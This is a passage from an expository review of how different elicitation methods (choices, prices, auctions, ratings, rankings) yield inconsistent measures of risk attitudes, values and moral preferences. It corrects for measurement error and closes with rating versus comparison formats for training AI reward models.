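Lichtenstein and Slovic compared those 49 pairs to find out which features of a bet affected students' choices and which affected their prices. Students chose the P bet 73% of the time when the $ bet carried the larger possible loss, but only 34% of the time when the P bet did. The size of the losses made no such difference to their prices. The larger the $ bet's prize was relative to the P bet's, the more students priced the $ bet above the P bet (a correlation of 0.55), but this ratio had almost no correlation with their choices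 (−0.03).

In *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice* (1988), Tversky, Sattath and Slovic proposed as a general explanation that the relative weight people put on an attribute depends on the task. They argued that the more important attribute gets more weight in choice than in matching, in which a person fills in a missing number to make two options equally good. Naming a certainty equivalent is a kind of matching, since the person fills in the sure amount they consider as good as the gamble.

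As an illustration, suppose a shopper compares two laptops and cares more about quality than about price. Laptop X scores 8 for quality and 4 for cheapness, and laptop Y scores 5 and 8. When she chooses, she puts a weight of 0.65 on quality and 0.35 on cheapness:

X = 0.65 × 8 + 0.35 × 4 = 6.60

Y = 0.65 × 5 + 0.35 × 8 = 6.05

She buys X. Now we hide X's price and ask how cheap X would have to be to be as good as Y. If this matching task leads her to weigh the two attributes equally, Y is worth 6.5, and X needs a cheapness score of 5 to equal it. X's actual cheapness score is only 4, so her answer implies that she prefers Y.

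One proposed reason is that choice is a qualitative task and matching is a quantitative one. A person choosing between options can take the one that is better on the attribute she cares about most, which is easy to justify. When she matches options, she has to decide how much of one attribute makes up for another. *Strategy Compatibility, Scale Compatibility, and the Prominence Effect* supports this explanation. In its experiments, people favoured the option that was better on the most important attribute more often when they chose, or judged how strongly they preferred one option, than when they matched the options or put a money value on them. Their answers on rating scales fell in between.

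Another mechanism is scale compatibility, in which people give more weight to an attribute when it is in the same units as the answer. For example, a question that asks for an answer in dollars leads people to give more weight to the dollar amounts in a bet. Those amounts may be easier to use because they need no conversion, or the question may direct people's attention to them.

Slovic, Griffin and Tversky, in *Compatibility Effects in Judgment and Choice*, tested this idea with predictions instead of preferences. They gave 77 Stanford students the 1986 market value, in billions of dollars, and the 1987 profit rank of each of 12 large companies. Half predicted each company's 1987 market value in dollars, and half predicted its rank in market value. Both groups had the same information and were estimating market value, so they should have put the companies in the same order.

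The students who predicted dollars gave the dollar figure 64% of the weight, while those who predicted ranks gave it 32%. This difference changed the predicted order of some companies. Chevron had the higher market value in 1986 and Dow Chemical the better profit rank. On average, the students who predicted dollars put Chevron ahead, at $21.3 billion against $20.5 billion, while those who predicted ranks put Dow ahead, at 26th against 30th.

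Lichtenstein and Slovic suggested that people set a price by anchoring, or starting from a salient number and adjusting it. Someone pricing the $ bet might start at the $16 prize and move down to allow for the poor odds and the possible loss. The bet's expected value is only $3.94, but people tend to stop adjusting too early. The P bet's $4 prize is already close to its expected value, so stopping early causes little error. This fits the first experiment, in which students on average priced the P bets 7 cents below their expected value and the $ bets $3.56 above it.

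Anchoring probably isn't the whole explanation. Slovic and colleagues gave 78 students pairs of people taking a history course. One person in each pair had the higher grade in another subject, and the other had the higher class rank. Half of the participants predicted who would get the higher grade in history, and half predicted who would get the higher rank. Nobody had to produce a number, so there was nothing to anchor on. The grade group still picked the person with the higher grade in the other subject 56% of the time, compared with 49% in the rank group. The difference was much larger in the numerical version of the company task (72% and 39%), so anchoring may account for much of the effect there.

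Scale compatibility is worse at explaining results from the price lists that Csermely and Rabas studied. If a list with changing probabilities drew attention to probability, people should have favoured the sure amount and looked cautious, but most looked strongly risk-seeking. The theory may not apply to price lists, since people choose between options in each row rather than give a number.

The evidence for prospect theory also depends on whether people price gambles or choose between options. The theory predicts a fourfold pattern: people seek risk when they have a small chance of a gain or a large chance of a loss, and avoid it when they have a large chance of a gain or a small chance of a loss. *The Fourfold Pattern of Risk Attitudes in Choice and Pricing Tasks* (Harbaugh, Krause and Vesterlund, 2010) found this pattern when people stated how much they would pay. When people chose between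 a gamble and its expected value, the pattern disappeared, and their choices were hard to distinguish from random. A model fitted to the prices would wrongly predict that the same people would choose a small chance of a gain over its expected value.

### Selling, buying and bidding

Even selling and buying prices for the same gamble can imply different risk attitudes. In Lichtenstein and Slovic's experiments, sellers asked on average for more than double the expected value of the $ bets, while buyers offered slightly less than the expected value. A researcher would class the sellers as risk-seeking and the buyers as mildly risk-averse. The comparison is rough because the experiments used different bets. One $ bet in the selling experiment had a $40 prize, while no prize in the buying experiment was above $10. A bet with a larger prize can be overpriced by more.

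Loss aversion is a common explanation for the gap between buying and selling prices. Suppose someone values having a lottery ticket as much as gaining $4 and counts whatever she gives up double. As a seller, she gives up the ticket and needs $8 to make up for it. As a buyer, she gives up money, so she will pay only $2. She feels the same about the gamble itself in both cases. People may also ask for a lot and offer little out of bargaining habit, even when the experimenter's rules make this pointless.

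Auctions provide another way to infer r. In a sealed-bid auction where the highest bidder wins and pays her own bid, a higher bid raises her chance of winning but leaves her less profit if she wins. Suppose there are n bidders, each knows what the item is worth to her, and these values are spread evenly between zero and some maximum. In the standard equilibrium, a bidder with coefficient r (below 1) and value v bids

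b = v × (n − 1)/(n − r)

A risk-neutral person in an auction with four bidders bids $7.50 for an item worth $10 to her. Someone with r = 0.5 bids $8.57, giving up some profit to reduce the risk of winning nothing. An economist who sees high bids can therefore conclude that the bidders are risk-averse.

In *Risk preference instability across institutions*, Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe (2005) had the same people play repeatedly, for cash, under three sets of market rules, including a pricing procedure for selling a risky asset and an English clock auction, in which the price rises until bidders drop out. Their estimates of each person's r differed significantly between the sets of rules. Isaac and James (2000) had also found people who looked risk-averse under one set of rules and risk-seeking under another. People looked risk-averse in sealed-bid auctions where the winner pays her own bid, and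 risk-seeking in the pricing procedure or the English auction.

However, people may bid high for reasons unrelated to risk. A bidder may enjoy winning, fear the regret of losing narrowly, or overestimate her rivals. Each of these would raise her bid, and the formula would convert the higher bid into a higher r. Part of the inconsistency between institutions could therefore come from using the wrong theory of bidding.

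Markets can also reduce inconsistency. Collins and James (2015) report that Cox and Grether (1996) found fewer preference reversals when they replaced the usual individual pricing procedure with markets involving several people. Collins and James point out that this changed the setting as well as the procedure. We therefore can't assume that people would price a bet the same way alone as in a market.

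### Gambles that people read about, sample or play

In most of these experiments, people read the odds. Outside the laboratory, they often have to learn the odds from experience, and this changes how much rare events affect their choices. In *Decisions from Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004), Hertwig, Barron, Weber and Erev had some people read descriptions of gambles while others sampled the outcomes by clicking on a screen. Those who read the descriptions chose as if rare outcomes were more likely than they really were, as prospect theory predicts, while those who sampled chose as if rare outcomes were less likely. Psychologists call this difference the description-experience gap.

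Small samples explain part of the gap between choices people make from experience and choices they make from stated odds. If a ticket has a 5% chance of paying $100, a person who tries it ten times has a 60% chance of never seeing it win (0.95¹⁰). She may then reasonably treat it as almost worthless, while someone who reads "5%" gives the prize too much weight. Because the two have different information, their different choices don't by themselves show that the format changed anyone's attitude to risk. Researchers disagree about how much of the gap remains when people see samples that match the true odds.

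In the balloon task, too, a preference model based only on the number of pumps cannot distinguish a player who dislikes risk from one who stopped because she saw a few early bursts.

How a question looks on the screen seems to matter less than the kind of answer it requires. Under new legislation, Dutch pension funds and insurers must measure their members' risk attitudes at least every five years, so funds want to know whether a more engaging survey would give different results. *A comparison of risk preference elicitation methods and presentation formats* compares a "serious game" with a traditional questionnaire among members of a construction-sector pension fund. Both measured risk attitudes with three methods: a sequence of choices, a single choice and convex time budgets.

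The method and personal characteristics such as age and type of work both influenced measured risk preferences more than the presentation did. These are the three methods that gave Goossens and colleagues such different values of r, so the presentation could have less influence than the method and still matter to a fund. Including the time budgets may also exaggerate the influence of the method, because they may measure something other than willingness to take risks. Still, a fund that turns its questionnaire into a game should not expect this to remove the disagreement between methods.

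### Distorted preferences and constructed preferences

Psychologists and economists have drawn different conclusions from these effects. Slovic and colleagues argue that people construct their preferences while answering rather than simply reporting them. Tversky wrote that perhaps the main observation calling for this view is that choices depend on how preferences are elicited. On this account, the student who chose the P bet but priced the $ bet higher had no settled ranking of the two before the experimenter asked. He formed one in response to each question, based on whatever that question made salient.

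The rival view is that he did have a ranking, but one or both questions distorted it. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues, 2026) cites Freeman and colleagues (2019), who regard single choices as the "gold standard" and conclude that price lists must be biased. Others suggest that people perceive value imprecisely and that each procedure turns this imprecision into a different bias.

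If the distortion view is right, a researcher who knows how each format biases answers should be able to correct for the bias and recover the same preference from every format. Clear explanations, practice and real money should also bring a person's answers closer together. If people construct their preferences, there may be no common preference to recover. Practice might make their answers more consistent, but the answer they settle on could depend on how they practised. Format could have regular effects under either view, so finding that people favour gambles with large prizes when they set prices does not show which view is right.

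The evidence on whether practice and incentives reduce preference reversals is mixed. Lichtenstein and Slovic's reversals persisted despite real money and repeated reminders. This is harder to explain if reversals come from careless mistakes than if pricing has a built-in bias, since a student can carefully repeat a biased answer. Reversals became less common in market experiments, which could mean that the market corrected people's mistakes or that other people's bids gave them a value to adopt.

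When the students predicted companies' market values, the units they answered in changed their estimates, even though the true values did not depend on their opinions. Response scales can therefore distort judgments about something that already exists. This makes it plausible that they also distort settled preferences, but it does not show that people have such preferences.

O'Donoghue and colleagues devised more direct tests. They point out that a group's choices and prices can disagree even if nobody's preferences change, because one method may produce more errors than the other. Suppose everyone prefers the safer bet and chooses it 90% of the time, but prices it higher only 60% of the time because pricing is harder. The group would look more cautious when choosing than when pricing. If errors are equally likely in either direction, stable preferences require only that each person favour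 the same bet more than half the time under both methods.

Researchers applied this reasoning to 323 earlier experiments and to another 424 in which each person gave both choices and valuations. In roughly 70–80% of the experiments, people looked more cautious when choosing than when valuing. Yet even under the strictest assumptions, the results were statistically incompatible with stable preferences in only 20% of the 323 earlier experiments and 12% of the other 424.

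The result was very different when O'Donoghue and colleagues compared each person's choices with her own valuations. They sorted the second set of data into 84 groupings and, assuming that preferences and errors both follow bell curves, rejected stable preferences in about 80% of them. The differences had no consistent direction. People tended to be more cautious in their choices when comparing a sure amount with a two-outcome gamble, but more cautious in their valuations when the gamble had three outcomes. When both options were two-outcome gambles, neither method consistently made people more cautious.

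This is evidence against a stable preference measured with unbiased error, although the bell-curve assumption could be wrong instead. It is also evidence against the idea that pricing always makes people look bolder by a fixed amount. So a preference model could not convert prices into choices by adding a constant to r. It would need a correction that also depended on the kind of gamble.

The tests do not rule out every version of the distortion view, because the bias that distorts a stable preference could vary with the gamble. But if the bias can vary freely, this version can explain any set of answers, so it needs a stricter test. A researcher could estimate a person's r and the biases from some gambles and formats, then predict her answers to new ones. If the predictions were accurate, the stable preference would help explain her answers.

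The closest existing evidence is discouraging for the distortion view. In Pedroni and colleagues' data, people's prospect theory parameters barely correlated between tasks, and people may also have changed their strategies. But random error weakens such correlations even if the underlying preferences are stable, so we can't use them to settle whether the distortion view is right until we know how much error each estimate contains.

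## How much of the disagreement is measurement error?

Two tests of exactly the same attitude would still disagree if people sometimes misread a row, lost concentration or picked between two close options on a whim. Psychologists use a formula to work out how much random error of this kind lowers a correlation:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of test 1 × reliability of test 2)

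The true correlation is the one we would find if neither test contained any error.

### Correcting a correlation for error

The formula treats each score as the sum of a true score and an error. A correlation is the covariance of two sets of scores (how far they vary together) divided by the product of their standard deviations. Random errors don't vary together, so they leave the covariance unchanged, but they increase the standard deviations and so make the correlation smaller. If a test's reliability is 0.25, only a quarter of the variance in its scores comes from differences in true scores. Its standard deviation is then twice what it would be without error, and its correlation with any other measure is half what it would be.

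Bagaïni and colleagues reported reliabilities of 0.25 for behavioural measures and 0.61 for self-ratings. Even if the underlying traits were perfectly related, the two kinds of measure would correlate at only 0.39, the square root of the product of their reliabilities. Dividing the observed correlation of about 0.1 by 0.39 gives a true correlation of roughly 0.26. Measurement error therefore reduces the correlation by more than half, and a larger sample would make the observed figure more precise but wouldn't correct for this. Even without error, a person's self-rating would explain only about 7% of the variance in her choices between gambles.

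The correction assumes that the errors in the two tests are independent of each other and of the true scores. If someone takes both tests on a day when she feels unusually reckless, both scores will overstate her usual willingness to take risks. Shared errors like these make both the observed and the corrected correlations too high. If people play safe in one task to balance a risk in another, both correlations will be too low.

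The formula also treats any repeated pattern in a person's answers as real. Suppose a student always switches in the middle of a price list because the middle seems reasonable. Her answers will be perfectly reliable but will depend little on her attitude to risk, and correcting for random error won't remove the effect of her habit.

### Asking the same question twice

In *Experimenting with Measurement Error* (2019), Gillen, Snowberg and Yariv developed a way to correct for error when people answer the same question twice. Their method uses the second answer as an "instrument" for the first, meaning a variable related to the person's true attitude but not to the error in her first answer.

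Suppose students do the investment task twice, and we want to know how their investments relate to the number of boxes they take in the bomb task. Among students whose second investments differ by €1, the one who invested more takes five more boxes on average. But if half of the variance in investments is error, their first investments differ by only 50 cents on average. A real difference of 50 cents therefore goes with five boxes, and one of €1 goes with ten. A researcher who used one investment per student would have found only five boxes per euro. Gillen, Snowberg and Yariv's method also swaps the roles of the two investments and combines the results to use all the data.

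If people repeat both tasks, we can also correct the correlation between the tasks for measurement error. Suppose repeated answers correlate at 0.6 in one task and 0.5 in the other, while answers to different tasks correlate at 0.3. The corrected correlation is 0.3/√(0.6 × 0.5), or about 0.55.

Gillen, Snowberg and Yariv applied their methods to repeated surveys of students at the California Institute of Technology, who answered for real money. They replicated three classic experiments and found that the results changed substantially once they accounted for measurement error. They warn that ignoring this error may lead researchers to identify "new" phenomena that don't exist. For example, two tests of a single attitude, each with a reliability of 0.5, would correlate at only 0.5, and a researcher could easily conclude that the tests measured two different attitudes.

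The second answer is a valid instrument only if its error is uncorrelated with the error in the first. If someone remembers her first answer, or misunderstands the task in the same way both times, she will repeat her error, and the method will count it as part of her risk attitude.

### Averaging several answers

Errors also partly cancel out when researchers average several answers. If k answers are equally reliable and their errors are independent, the reliability of their average is

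k × reliability / (1 + (k − 1) × reliability)

If one answer has a reliability of 0.25, the average of four has a reliability of 0.57, and the average of seven 0.70. But averaging helps less when the tests measure different things. Averaging four choices between gambles would raise their correlation with self-ratings from 0.10 to only about 0.15, because the true correlation is still 0.26.

Menkhoff and Sakha (2014), in *Multiple-Item Risk Measures*, averaged the results of different methods instead of repeating one method. They measured the risk attitudes of 760 people in rural Thailand in seven ways: two self-ratings, a hypothetical investment question and four tasks for real money. They checked how well each measure explained 11 kinds of behaviour, such as buying lottery tickets, borrowing and taking out insurance. Each single measure was significantly related to between one and five of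 these behaviours, while the average of all seven was significantly related to nine. Averages of two or three well-chosen measures also did better than any single measure.

Menkhoff and Sakha attribute the improvement to lower noise. Another possible reason is that the average combines measures related to different behaviours. A self-rating about finance may help explain borrowing while a task with losses helps explain lottery spending, so their average could be related to both even if neither measure contained much error. Either explanation is a reason to use several measures when studying behaviour in general. But an average of different methods could predict answers to one particular task less well than repeated answers to that task, because the other methods dilute whatever is specific to it.

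Two of the Thai measures were nearly the same question. In one, people picked one of five coin tosses, where the worst outcome was a loss of 30 baht. In the other, every payoff was 30 baht higher. People received 30 baht in the first version to cover the possible loss, so each coin toss left them with the same sums in both versions. Choices in the two versions correlated at only 0.43, which was the highest correlation among the 21 pairs of measures. The disagreement between them must come from random error or from the effect of describing an outcome as a loss.

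### Errors that change the level of r

Random error can also change the average r, by different amounts in different tasks. Crosetto and Filippin used simulations to study error that comes from how a task works. The simplest example is a group of people who answer every task at random. The table gives their average answer in four of the tasks described earlier, and the r that a researcher would infer from it.

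| Method | Average random answer | Implied r |
|---|---|---|
| Five ordered gambles | the third | 0.4 to 0.7 |
| €4 to invest | €2.00 | 0.32 |
| Holt and Laury's price list | 5 safe choices | 0.15 to 0.41 |
| 100 boxes, one bomb | 50 boxes | 0 |

The group would look clearly risk-averse on the ordered gambles and risk-neutral with the boxes. People who answer carefully but occasionally slip would show the same effect more weakly. A risk-neutral person should invest all €4, so any slip would make her look cautious, whereas with the boxes she can err in either direction.

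This kind of error doesn't seem to be the main reason Holzmeister and Stefan's four methods gave different levels of r. If random answers had caused the differences, the boxes should have produced one of the lowest estimates, but they produced the second highest.

### Unequal noise in choices and prices

The tests by O'Donoghue and colleagues assume that a gamble is worth a certain amount to each person. When a person states the gamble's value, she reports that amount plus a random error. When she chooses between the gamble and a sure payment, she acts as if the gamble were worth that amount plus a different random error. Both errors average zero, but their typical sizes may differ.

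Suppose a gamble is worth $20 to everyone, and errors have a standard deviation of $12 in choices and $6 in stated values. If the experimenter offers a sure $17 instead of the gamble, 40% of people will choose it, but only 31% will state a value below $17, so people will look more cautious when they choose. If the sure amount is $23, 60% will choose it and 69% will state a value below $23, so people will look bolder when they choose.

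One kind of preference reversal can also be more common than the other because people make mistakes at different rates when choosing and pricing. Suppose everyone prefers the $ bet, but 40% choose the P bet by mistake and 20% price the P bet higher by mistake. If these mistakes are independent, 32% will choose the P bet and price the $ bet higher, while only 12% will do the opposite. So a large excess of one kind of reversal doesn't prove that preferences changed.

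The usual test is based on the assumption that, if preferences are stable, equal shares of people will favour the safer option under both methods. It would have rejected stable preferences in 67% of the 323 earlier experiments and 55% of the 424 newer ones. Allowing for unequal noise reduced these rejection rates to 20% and 12%.

However, a test that uses only group shares is very easy to pass. In Lichtenstein and Slovic's first experiment, students chose the P bet 51% of the time but priced it higher only about 12% of the time. The model can almost fit these shares if everyone preferred the $ bet and chose nearly at random. But the students rated their preferences as fairly strong, which suggests that they were not choosing at random.

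O'Donoghue and colleagues could test the model more strictly with the newer experiments, which contain 68,448 pairs of a choice and a stated value from the same person. The model did well for whole groups. People chose the safer option 36% of the time when their group valued it less, on average, than the riskier one, and 65% of the time when their group valued it more.

The model did worse at predicting the choices of individuals. If the average person values a gamble at $30 and one person says $20, part of the gap is probably error. Her real value is likely somewhat above $20, so she should usually turn down a sure $20. In the data, people whose stated value nearly matched an offer below the group average still took the safer option 55% of the time. Either their preferences differed between the two methods or the model's assumptions about noise were wrong. The model requires stated values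 to be distributed symmetrically, but their median was $2.77 above the mean.

Choices were about twice as variable as stated values, which suggests that choices contain more noise if preferences are stable. In about 70% of the observations, the safer option was also the less attractive one by the group's average valuation. Together, these would make people look more cautious when choosing, as in the $17 example. This may be why most experiments seem to show more caution in choices, even though the stricter estimates have no consistent direction.

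The estimates also roughly indicate how much disagreement remains after allowing for noise. In the middle half of the 84 groupings, the gap between average preferences in choices and in valuations ranged from about $5 in one direction to $6 in the other. The average stated value was around $32. A second estimation method gave a somewhat wider range.

Choices and stated values correlated at 0.36 on average. Under the model's assumptions, noise can only lower this figure, so the true correlation is at least 0.36. It could be as high as 1, because the data don't separate noise from real differences between people. Gillen, Snowberg and Yariv's method could have narrowed this range if people had made each choice and given each value twice.

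### Misunderstanding and complexity

Some errors are systematic, because a person who doesn't understand a task may make the same mistake each time. Caferra, Morone and Pierno (2025), in *Experimental methods*, looked for such mistakes among 97 economics students in Bari. Each student chose one gamble from an ordered list and, in a separate task, completed a price list with 10 or 20 rows. After making their choices in each task, students practised for 24 unpaid rounds, rolling a 20-sided die and writing down the result and what they would have earned. Then they made their choices again. The researchers counted every wrong entry as an error.

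In the price lists, students who made more errors during practice made more safe choices at the end, even after the researchers adjusted for their initial choices. The ordered lists showed no such link. If confusion makes people cautious only in the price lists, which are more complicated, it would create a gap between the two methods that is unrelated to risk attitudes.

The effect was small, though. Each error was associated with 0.07 more safe choices, or about one more for every 15 errors. When Caferra and colleagues compared the lists separately, only the 20-row list showed a clear difference between students who made errors and those who did not. A wrong entry may also reflect carelessness rather than misunderstanding. But the analysis excluded tasks that students had not completed correctly, which affected 25 of the 97 students, so it may understate how much confusion matters.

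The first and last choices correlated at about 0.7 in both price lists, but at only 0.34 and 0.37 in the ordered lists. No group repeated the tasks without practice, so it is hard to tell how much of the change came from it. Any correction for measurement error is also uncertain, because estimates of reliability vary so much. When students in Vienna repeated Holt and Laury's list after half an hour, their answers correlated at only 0.23. If two such lists correlated at 0.2 and both had a reliability of 0.23, the corrected correlation would be 0.87, and we would conclude that they measure almost the same thing. A reliability of 0.7 would lower the corrected correlation to 0.29, which would suggest that they mostly measure different things.

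The economist Ryan Oprea makes a much stronger claim about mistakes in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity* (2024). He compared gambles with "mirrors", which look similar but involve no risk. For example, suppose ten of 100 boxes contain $25 each and the rest are empty. In the gamble, a person receives the contents of one box drawn at random. In the mirror, she receives the average of all the boxes, which is $2.50 for certain. Anyone who values the mirror at more than $2.50 has made a mistake, because her attitude to risk can't explain it when there is no risk.

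People still valued the mirrors much as they valued the gambles. They behaved as if they overweighted small probabilities and underweighted large ones, even though the mirrors had no probabilities. The people who did this most with mirrors also tended to do it most with gambles. Oprea concludes that much of the behaviour that prospect theory describes comes from the difficulty of combining many numbers rather than from preferences about risk.

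In a comment on the paper, Daniel Banki, Uri Simonsohn and colleagues argued that many participants had misunderstood the mirrors. In their reanalysis, participants who made no errors on the comprehension questions valued the mirrors close to their exact worth but still showed the usual pattern for gambles. Oprea disputes this interpretation. It is hard to settle the matter from the participants who made no errors, because they are probably also better at calculating averages. We would expect them to make fewer mistakes with mirrors whether or not complexity explains how other people treat gambles.

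If Oprea is even partly right, two methods could agree after correction for random error because people make the same mistakes in both, even if neither method reveals their preferences. Someone who overvalues long shots because she finds the arithmetic hard may do so in every list of gambles. Her answers would be reliable and correlate across lists, but they would not show that she wants to take long shots.

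### Why the correction matters more for similar tasks

When two measures are equally reliable, their correlation can be corrected for measurement error by dividing it by their reliability. The table shows the results of this correction for the average correlations within each category, from Bagaïni and colleagues' panels and from Frey and colleagues' sessions in Basel and Berlin. For Frey and colleagues' data, the reliability is the correlation between two tests six months apart.

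| | Bagaïni and colleagues, before | After | Frey and colleagues, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Propensity | 0.41 | 0.67 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Frequency | 0.21 | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| Behavioural | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.08 | 0.17 |

These figures are rough because they apply an average reliability to an average correlation. The 0.80 is especially uncertain because it would fall to 0.61 if the reliability of the behavioural measures were 0.33, as it is for investment choices. Even so, measurement error could account for most of the disagreement between behavioural measures in the panels, while it accounts for little of it in Basel and Berlin.

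The most likely reason is that the tasks in the panels, mostly choices between gambles, were more alike than those in Basel and Berlin, which included the balloon and card games. Removing random error does not make a price list and a balloon game more similar. This explanation fits Bagaïni and colleagues' findings that reliability explained less than 1% of the variance in how well measures agreed, and that measures agreed best when they matched in category and domain.

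The pension fund members' answers are the clearest case where measurement error explains little of the disagreement. Their time budgets correlated at 0.01 with their choices between uncertain pensions. Even if every task had a reliability of only 0.25, correcting for measurement error would raise that correlation to 0.04. The same correction would raise the correlation between the two tasks with uncertain pensions from 0.46 to 1.84. Correlations can't exceed 1, so at least one of those tasks must have a reliability considerably above 0.25.

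## Do ratings, rankings and choices agree about values other than risk?

Studies of personal values, moral choices and opinions of AI-written text suggest that people are often no more consistent when they have nothing to calculate than when they choose between gambles. Many people find it hard to combine probabilities with sums of money, as gambles require, but this may not be the main reason why measures of risk attitudes disagree.

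### Rating and ranking personal values

People who rank values put them in order of importance, so they can move one up only by moving another down. People who rate values score each one separately and can call all of them extremely important. The psychologist Milton Rokeach asked people to rank two lists of 18 values, including freedom and family security. Shalom Schwartz's later survey asks people to rate values such as security and tradition.

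In 1980, the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults, included an experiment on 13 qualities people might want in a child, such as honesty, obedience and curiosity. Some people picked the three most desirable qualities and the three least important, then the single most desirable and the single least important. Others rated every quality on a five-point scale. Alwin and Krosnick compared the two methods in *The measurement of values in surveys*. *The Measurement of Values for Children* covers the same experiment, using the answers of 973 parents.

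On average, the two groups of parents put the qualities in almost the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.966. Honesty came first in both groups and "acting like a child should" last. A researcher who only wants to know what a population values most could therefore use either method.

However, the relationships between the qualities differed greatly between the two methods. Parents who rated self-direction (curiosity, sound judgement) highly also tended to rate conformity (obedience, good manners) highly, with a correlation of 0.68. Among parents who gave rankings, self-direction and conformity were opposite ends of a single scale.

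The choice between ranking and rating affects how qualities correlate. Ranks add up to the same total for everyone, so one quality can rise only if another falls. With 13 equally variable qualities, this alone makes the average correlation between two of them −1/12, and with two qualities it would be −1. Ratings tend to make correlations more positive, because some people give high scores to everything. If one parent rates obedience 5 and curiosity 4, and another rates them 3 and 2, their rankings are identical. The ratings suggest that the first parent cares more about both qualities, but she may just use the scale more generously.

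*The Measurement of Values for Children* uses the difference between each parent's self-direction and conformity scores to remove the effect of generous scoring. Even then, the parents' education, occupation, income, race and religion explained only 27% of the variation in the ratings, compared with 44% in the rankings. Protestants valued self-direction less than people who were neither Protestant nor Catholic in the rankings but more in the ratings, although the difference in the ratings was too small to distinguish from zero.

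*The Measurement of Values for Children* concludes that rankings are the better measure. But their stronger link with social background doesn't prove that they are closer to what parents value, and none of the background characteristics is a behaviour. Each parent also used only one format, so the experiment can't show whether a person's ratings and rankings would match.

The same work reviews earlier studies of Rokeach's values that help fill this gap. Ratings and rankings again put the values in a similar order on average, but each person's two orders agreed much less, mainly because people gave several values the same rating. Rankings were slightly more stable when people repeated them. However, Rankin and Grube (1980) found that ratings were somewhat better at predicting other measures, and *Rankings, ratings and the measurement of values* (Maio, Roese and colleagues, 1996) also reports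 evidence that ratings are more valid.

Krosnick and Alwin, in *A test of the form-resistant correlation hypothesis*, examine the assumption that a value's correlations with other variables are the same whether people rate or rank values. The 1980 experiment is evidence against it. A preference model learned from either format could therefore reproduce a population's average order of values and still be wrong about which people hold which values.

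### The same moral question, asked again

As with the price lists in Vienna, people do not always give the same answer when asked a moral question again. For *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney. The patients differed in, for example, how many years of life they would gain and how long they had been waiting. Participants answered 60 such questions in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs of patients came up in every session, with the order of the patients and their details shuffled to make the repetition harder to notice.

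The larger of two studies had 52 participants. They almost always gave the same answers about three easy pairs, but departed from their own usual choice 12–14% of the time for three controversial pairs.

Two answers from the same person conflict more often than this. If she picks one patient 86% of the time, two of her answers will differ with a probability of 24% (2 × 0.86 × 0.14). A model that copied one of her answers would correctly predict another only 76% of the time, even in the same format.

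Haste and slips do not seem to be the main cause. Participants had to confirm each choice in a window, and they went back in fewer than 2% of cases. They also took longer on answers that differed from their usual choice.

People were least consistent when they valued the two patients almost equally. Boerstler and colleagues estimated these values by fitting the Bradley-Terry rule to each person's answers. An indifferent person can pick a different patient each time without changing her values. But close comparisons also reveal the most about how she trades one consideration against another, so the most useful answers for fitting a model are the least reliable.

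Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each session and compared the models' predictions for all possible pairs of patients. Two models of the same person agreed on 80% of the pairs, while models of two different people agreed on 73%. Models from different sessions agreed on 89% for simulated participants who followed one fixed rule. They conclude that real people change how they decide from one session to the next.

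The gap between 80% and 89% could also come from random errors, which the simulated participants never made. Also, comparisons between different people used models based on all of each person's answers, while comparisons of a person with themselves used models based on only one session each. This probably makes people look less consistent with themselves, relative to others, than they are.

In a larger study, *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) analysed 404 people who completed at least three sessions. On average, they changed their answers 6–20% of the time, and more often when each patient had several advantages over the other. Models of the same person also agreed less when the sessions were further apart. As with self-rated risk attitudes, this decline over time suggests real change and not just random error.

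Some participants took fewer features into account as the study went on. They may have worked out their priorities or got tired of similar questions. Others seemed to vary at random. Models' error rates in predicting choices were 5–16% higher for unstable participants than for stable ones.

People change their minds about other moral questions at similar rates. Boerstler and colleagues cite an experiment by Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2023) in which 8–20% of participants changed their answer about whether to sacrifice some people to save others.

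### Rating and comparing AI outputs

AI developers can train reward models on either ratings or comparisons. To find out whether the two agree, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, had Alpaca-7B, a small language model, write several replies to each instruction in a set. Annotators scored single replies from 1 to 7 and, separately, compared two replies and said which was better or that they were equal. The researchers then converted the ratings into rankings, treating the higher-scored reply as preferred and equal scores as a tie. The table compares the results for 500 pairs of replies judged by people.

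| Result | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Ratings and comparison matched | 40.6% |
| Ratings tied, comparison had a winner | 27.5% |
| Comparison tied, ratings had a winner | 17.5% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% |

The two formats agreed on 40.6% of the pairs, only a little more than the 33% or so expected if they were unrelated. Most of the disagreements involved a tie. When both formats produced a winner, it was the same one 66% of the time.

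Many ties probably come from the rating scale, since two replies of slightly different quality can both deserve a 6. Villemaud, Sankagiri and Grossglauser (2025), in *Ranking Items from Discrete Ratings*, worked out how much information coarse scales lose. In their model, everyone agrees on the order of the items but rates each one only as good or bad, using a personal cut-off. Ratings can separate two items only if somebody's cut-off falls between them. Doubling the number of items therefore quadruples the number of people needed for a nearly perfect ranking, whereas with direct comparisons it only slightly more than doubles the number of answers needed. A seven-point scale would lose less information, but ratings can still produce ties between replies even when people have a firm order of preference.

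It is hard to tell how much of the remaining disagreement comes from the format. Bansal and colleagues also found that one annotator's comparison matched the majority view of three others 62.7% of the time, counting half a point when only one side called a tie. Scored the same way, the ratings and comparisons in the table above agree 63% of the time. So changing the format may cause no more disagreement than changing the annotator. To separate the two effects, each annotator would have to rate and compare the same replies, preferably more than once.

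The annotators' explanations don't settle the question either. Bansal and colleagues report that annotators tended to give denser replies higher ratings but to prefer accuracy when comparing replies. In one of their examples, however, the annotators who compared the replies favoured the denser one, while those who rated them marked it down.

The format also affected which trained system looked better. Bansal and colleagues had too few human answers to train reward models, so they used GPT-3.5 to produce ratings and comparisons and trained one reward model on each. Alpaca generated 64 replies to each of 553 new instructions, and the researchers kept the reply that each reward model scored highest. People judged these replies against those of a stronger language model. The table shows how many percentage points each reward model added to Alpaca's win rate.

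| Reward model | People compared replies | People rated replies |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on comparisons | 11.2 | 4.3 |
| Trained on ratings | 5.3 | 5.0 |

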